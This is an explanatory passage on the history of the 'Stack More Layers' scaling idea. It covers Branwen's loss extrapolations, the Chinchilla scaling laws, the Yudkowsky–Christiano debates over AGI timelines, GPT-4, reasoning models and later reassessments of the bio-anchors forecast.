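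Others made the same comparison. In a comment under Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Daniel Kokotajlo later wrote that much of what the post said about AlphaGo Zero also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a simple, off-the-shelf design and a lot of compute had again beaten specialised methods. The two cases are close in cost as well. Branwen put GPT-3's training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about twice OpenAI's estimate of 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero. (A petaflop/s-day is what a computer gets through in a day at a million billion operations per second.)

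"Just" is an exaggeration in either case. AlphaGo Zero combined its network with a search through possible moves and learned from games it played against itself, and adding layers would not have supplied the search or the games.

### Extrapolating the curve

To estimate what a still larger model might achieve, Branwen used the line that OpenAI had fitted to the GPT-3 family:

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

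Here *C* is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640, which gives a loss of 1.73. Using a thousand times as much compute multiplies the loss by 1,000 to the power of −0.048, or 0.72, which gives 1.24.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* states that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the two figures appear to be in different units. Branwen calculated GPT-2's figure by taking the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of about 10, which he read from a graph. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The result, 3.32, is in bits, whereas the formula behind GPT-3's figure gives nats.

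| Model | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | not used here | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| GPT-3, from the formula | 3,640 | 1.73 | 2.50 |
| Hypothetical successor | 3,640,000 | 1.24 | 1.80 |

Measured in the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter, though this figure is rough because the two models were tested on different texts. The correction doesn't weaken Branwen's argument much and may strengthen it. If a fall of a quarter was enough to produce GPT-3's new abilities, the further 28% fall that the formula predicts for the successor looks more impressive than it did when the earlier fall was thought to be a half.

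A more serious problem is that the line could not be trusted that far. *The Final "Ilya's Papers to Carmack" Paper*, a plain-language review of Kaplan and colleagues' work, explains a contradiction they had found between two of their own formulas. One limits how much any model can learn from a given amount of text, while the other predicts that loss will fall steadily as compute grows, even though the amount of text barely increases. At around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, the predicted loss drops below the limit, so at least one of the formulas must fail by then. The exact point depends heavily on the fitted constants. But 10,000 petaflop/s-days is less than three times GPT-3's compute, and Branwen's hypothetical successor would use 364 times that 10,000.

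### Chinchilla and the missing text

DeepMind researchers found part of the answer two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and text:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is again the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, a floor that Branwen's formula lacks. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little training text. Enlarging the model shrinks only the second term, so past a certain point adding parameters barely reduces the loss.

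Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so on a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on less text. The two exponents, α and β, were nearly equal, which means that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times as much text. Two other methods of estimation gave almost the same answer.

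Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong partly because they shrank the steps of gradient descent on the same schedule for all their models, whatever the amount of text. Developers usually shrink these steps as training proceeds, and the small steps at the end lower the loss. The loss measured halfway through a run is therefore higher than it would be if the run had been planned to stop there, and this distorted the comparison between larger models and longer training. Many of their models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best model size grows a little more slowly at large computing budgets than a straight line suggests.

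For a direct test, Hoffmann and colleagues used as much compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also did better on pure text-prediction benchmarks, but Hoffmann and colleagues gave those results less weight because a larger training set is more likely to contain test material.

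Both models have 80 layers. Gopher is larger only because its layers are twice as wide, so the number of layers explains nothing about which of them is better. The amount of text per parameter explains much more:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
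| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

By these estimates, a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as were used. Developers had spent two years making models larger, as the meme recommends, without increasing the training data to match. Only two training runs were done at the largest scale, which is weak support for extrapolating much further, but the difference between their results is hard to dismiss.

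Chinchilla refuted one recipe for scaling but not the strong scaling hypothesis, since a smaller model outperformed larger ones by training on more data, without a new kind of algorithm. It did make one of Branwen's doubts more pressing. Branwen had guessed from the graphs that models with 10 trillion parameters would solve many 2020 benchmarks. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that training such a model properly would take 216 trillion tokens, more than 700 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

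Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to use the model afterwards. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter in use and 6 in training. Once users have put three times as many tokens through a model as it was trained on, running it has taken as much compute as training it. For a popular model, extra training compute is therefore worthwhile if the result is a smaller model that takes less compute to run.

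The idea that more compute produces better models is now commonplace. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) observes that people now regard scaling laws as obvious, almost trivial, and calls the idea the foundation of the whole AI industry. It also warns that scaling is harder in practice than it sounds.

### The sceptic in the makeup

After GPT-3, the people who had been the targets of the jokes began making them. Geoffrey Hinton, whom KDnuggets had teased in 2016 for answering everything with deeper networks, joked that extrapolating from GPT-3 made the answer to life, the universe and everything "just 4.398 trillion parameters". That number is 2 to the power of 42, and 42 is the answer in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Hinton was making fun of extrapolation, though he had spent decades on the side it favored.

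The clown-makeup template portrayed the sceptics as clowns. The example with the claims about grammatical errors and DALL-E is a university linguist's lecture slide. The wig goes on next to a prediction that language models won't manage complex inference about the real world within the speaker's lifetime, and the finished clown appears beside everything the lecturer is about to say on computational speech. The linguist is laughing at himself as much as at others, since he expects his own claims to age just as badly. The slide isn't about layers, but it reverses the comic's roles by making the careful expert the clown.

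Branwen had been a sceptic too. When first interested in AI, between 2004 and 2010, Branwen thought the scaling hypothesis looked like numerology, and even in 2020 had expected the gains to fade by about 100 billion parameters. "I was wrong and they were right," Branwen writes in the essay. Branwen also asks there whether people would soon be talking casually about models 100 times larger than GPT-3, trained on 100 times the data, including video, and joined to a system that learns and plans across thousands of tasks. A note dated 19 October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes." This assessment comes from Branwen's own site, and the forecast involved much more than adding layers.

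## The phrase in arguments about when AGI will arrive

By 2021, "Stack More Layers" had become a name for one possible route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), capitalized the phrase in a series of online conversations late that year. He doubted that this route would lead all the way to AGI, but he thought AGI might be close.

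### A forecast based on the brain

In one of these conversations, Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a forecast that Ajeya Cotra had made in 2020 for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that transforms the world, using several facts about biology as reference points, or "anchors". One anchor was the computation a brain does while a child grows up, and another was all the computation done by evolution. She gave most weight to artificial networks of about the brain's size, trained with the methods of the day.

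Yudkowsky summarised this kind of forecast as a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters that needs 10¹³ training steps of 10¹⁶ operations each. That is 10²⁹ operations in total, about 300,000 times the 3.1 × 10²³ that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 0.5% of the forecast's total.

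The number of steps came from the 2020 scaling laws, which Chinchilla soon overturned. If each step processes one token, Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would require 6 × 10¹⁵ steps, 600 times as many.

Yudkowsky had a more basic objection. Nobody would estimate a computer's power consumption from the brain's, because people know how differently the two use energy. He thought that anyone who knew how the first AGI used computation would find the brain's operation count just as poor a guide to how much it needed. Ngo was not convinced. He had become less inclined to expect a sudden leap in AI after learning more about how humans overtook chimpanzees, because humans did so partly through a rapid change in culture that AI training would not repeat.

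Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, called such forecasts "the trick that never works". In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy said that current methods might not make the brain-sized network perform like a brain, and that future methods might need a completely different amount of compute. Carl Shulman defended compute as the best single guide because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the amount of human research had grown by only a few. Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm has a range in which more compute helps a lot, and that a new algorithm often helps mainly by extending that range.

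Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, illustrated this with chess programs. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have made the win more than 1,000 times cheaper, so hardware seems to have mattered more. But the old software could not have reached 2015's level just by running on larger computers, so software looks much more important for explaining how chess programs got there.

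Animal brains are harder to interpret. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, which seems to support the importance of size. A sceptic in the discussion replied that counting neurons and measuring energy use can't detect differences in wiring. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman cited claims that IQ correlates with job success at 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, but at about 0.2 for simple manual work. He thought the benefit of intelligence would be smaller still for animals without hands. If so, a species might gain too little from a larger brain to outweigh the drawbacks, even if the larger brain were more intelligent.

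Doubting the brain-based forecast does not imply that AGI is far off, because AGI could need less compute than the forecast estimates as well as more. Yudkowsky expected AGI to need new ideas, and it is hard to predict when someone will have them. He wrote in 2021 that he would not be surprised if the final stage began in 2022 and was over by 2024, though he meant this as an admission of ignorance. According to *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, he thought a later GPT plus "a few other things" could lead to an AI that threatened humanity's survival.

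### Christiano's five-year forecast

Christiano had more faith in this approach. He did not think GPT-3 lacked some "core of generality", and he expected its successors to improve smoothly until they reached human level. In the comments under one of the conversations, he predicted that "stack more layers", known training methods and simple ways of using extra compute while a model runs would bring steady progress on tasks such as proving theorems, learning new skills and automating AI research. Within five years he expected only "crappy versions of all of them", not human-level performance.

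Yudkowsky thought science would be much harder than conversation. Ngo asked him to imagine a later GPT that could debate an economics professor competently. Yudkowsky answered that it could do so by rephrasing arguments it had read, which would not enable it to do science. He asked whether it would make good points that no economist had made before.

In October 2026, shortly before Christiano's five years were up, AI met that standard in theoretical computer science. The New York Times reported in "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science" (2026) that AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Researchers had believed that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of variables. The problem is to decide whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables.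 According to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026), OpenAI's result came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026). One of its internal models had found the core algorithm without human input.

Christiano was right to expect progress at proving theorems but underestimated its speed. Yudkowsky can still argue that the systems of 2026 contain the new ideas he thought were necessary. In 2021 he expected "a big architectural innovation, not Stack More Layers". Christiano replied that he could say whether he counted particular innovations as small or large if Yudkowsky named five possible ones. The best-known change since then is the heavy use of reinforcement learning, which alters how a network is trained but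 can leave its architecture unchanged. The refutation is strong evidence that AI can do original research, but it does not show how much of that ability came from size.

### The guess about GPT-4

In response to a 2021 report that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3, Yudkowsky also guessed more specifically that Stack More Layers had "basically stopped scaling in real output quality" at GPT-3's level. He reasoned that OpenAI could easily afford ten times as many parameters, so perhaps it saw little benefit in them. He thought GPT-4 might predict text as well as the trend implied and still not seem much smarter in conversation.

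Another commenter pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said GPT-4 would use a lot more compute, and suggested that OpenAI might have found a better use for it than enlarging the model. Yudkowsky replied that this would be a very different and "unnerving" development. Four months later, the Chinchilla paper showed that developers could use the extra compute to train on more text.

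OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives neither the model's size nor its training compute, so it doesn't show whether the earlier report about size was right. The newsletter SemiAnalysis later reported about 1.8 trillion parameters, roughly ten times as many as GPT-3, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

The guess about output quality was wrong. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, almost twice GPT-3's score. On a simulated bar exam, it scored around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from the initial training on text and that later tuning with human feedback had little effect on them.

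OpenAI had also predicted GPT-4's loss accurately from much smaller models. The largest of them used no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. The formula was

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where *C* is the training compute and *c* is a floor on the loss. The other two constants, *a* and *b*, set how quickly the loss approaches the floor, with *b* negative. OpenAI used a similar method to predict how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, this time from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. This is good evidence that more compute still brought predictable gains. Since OpenAI did not publish the model's design, it says little about the value of extra layers.

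On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 was "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us" and agreed that his intuition about stacking more Transformer layers had been wrong. Branwen later pointed out that this was a narrower mistake than thinking neural networks could never work. Yudkowsky had doubted that deep learning would go from early successes such as AlphaGo all the way to AGI.

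In another guess from 2021, Yudkowsky put less emphasis on size. He thought a network as large as GPT-3 could probably learn to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker, if someone found the right way to train it. He expected people to realise afterwards that the compute available in 2020 would have been enough.

### Believers and sceptics in 2022

Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, made the boldest case for scale. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play video games, describe pictures and control a robot arm. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" de Freitas wrote on Twitter. He then listed the remaining work, which included smarter memory, greater efficiency and innovative data. That work requires new methods as well as larger models, so his list did not fully support his claim that progress was now all about scale.

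Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the change more cautiously. He said that in about 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times larger, because the field lacked good algorithms. After GPT-3, he considered better algorithms "a bonus, not a necessity", because a larger model would do better at many practical tasks anyway. He added that this might not last forever.

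In March 2022, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argued in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, and that better text prediction did not amount to understanding. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. In 2024 he pointed to a study that found steady improvement required exponentially more training data.

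Believers in scaling can accept that finding, because a power law also implies that each further gain takes much more compute than the last. The disagreement is over whether the gains justify the extra compute and whether better methods can reduce it. GPT-4 was a large improvement only a year after Marcus's article, and AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the claim that deep learning was hitting a wall in 2022. Marcus's case for symbols has held up better, since OpenAI's refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, a symbolic program.

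### More steps without more layers

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted language models because they have a limited number of layers. GPT-3 sends its input through 96 layers to produce each token. In his example, inventing a gadget might take 500 insights, many of which depend on earlier ones. A model can't complete a long chain of new ideas if it runs out of layers first. Someone suggested using a much deeper model, which could use some layers to recover an idea and the rest to build on it. Byrnes agreed that more layers would allow more steps, but doubted that this would be enough.

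Reasoning models get more steps without adding layers by writing out intermediate results before they answer. Each new token takes another pass through the layers, with the earlier results as input. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working uses its layers 10,000 times, so it can follow a long chain of reasoning. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning that rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers.

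OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to the company's "Learning to Reason with LLMs" (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems in a difficult high-school mathematics competition with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Its accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, so developers could use additional compute to improve results without building a larger network. By one early estimate, the reinforcement learning in the first reasoning models added only about 1% to the cost of training, but their best results could require 30 times as much compute per use.

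Byrnes still expected language models to plateau, but he did not find this reassuring. In "AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective", he discussed Sarah Constantin's essay "Why I am not an AI doomer". Constantin agreed that AGI was possible, would kill everyone by default and would be difficult to make safe. She disagreed only with the claim that it would come soon from scaling language models, so Byrnes thought her essay needed a different title. In "Foom & Doom 1" (2025), he argued that a small group might discover a more brain-like kind of AI that needed surprisingly little compute, in which case AGI could arrive suddenly even if scaling stalled.

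### The end of the "age of scaling"

In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the 2010s had been the "age of scaling" and that researchers were now looking for the next thing. He also said that scaling "the right thing" mattered more than ever. His remarks attracted attention because he had helped found OpenAI and had been one of the leading supporters of scaling there. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* set them beside reports about Orion, a large model that OpenAI was developing. Orion was better than its predecessors at language but possibly not at programming, and it might cost more to run. Employees and researchers blamed a shortage of good text. OpenAI had added text written by earlier models, which made Orion resemble them in unwanted ways.

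OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its defenders said that it scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on a test of fixing real software bugs, which suggested that larger training runs still helped. They also argued that OpenAI had good reason to spend its money on reinforcement learning with smaller models once that brought larger gains for the same cost. The disappointing reports about Orion are compatible with a falling loss, because larger training runs can keep improving models while becoming a worse use of money than other methods.

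In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever redated the age of scaling to 2020–2025 and called the next period an age of research with big computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale alone would transform everything. Reasoning models support his view that new methods were needed, but they also gave developers another reason to buy compute.

Patel had earlier written *Will scaling work* as a debate between two characters, Believer and Skeptic. Skeptic extrapolated the scaling curves and concluded that an AI reliable enough to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations to train and need 100,000 times more text than seemed to exist. AI has since produced publishable research, although no training run of 2026 can have come close to 10³⁵ operations, which is about 200 million times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Skeptic had assumed that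 models would have to become good enough to write papers by predicting ordinary text ever more accurately, and made little allowance for better training methods.

Falling costs also favour better methods over size. Epoch AI estimated in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate. Computer chips don't become cheaper nearly that fast, so most of the saving probably comes from better training, smaller models and more efficient ways of running them.

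### What became of the brain-based forecast

Cotra originally forecast even odds of transformative AI by about 2050, and in 2022 she moved that date to about 2040. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, returned to her report in "What Happened With Bio Anchors?" (2026). He warns in the subtitle that getting one parameter wrong "can ruin the whole project".

The rate at which algorithms improve is one parameter that could do this. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed for language models had halved about every eight months. Over a decade, halving every two and a half years would reduce Yudkowsky's 10²⁹ operations 16-fold, to about 6 × 10²⁷, which is still 12 times the estimate for Grok 4. Halving every eight months would reduce them about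 33,000-fold, to 3 × 10²⁴, or roughly ten times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. The faster rate comes from measurements of text prediction and might not apply to AGI, but choosing between the two rates changes the answer by a factor of 2,000, even with the same estimate of the brain's size.
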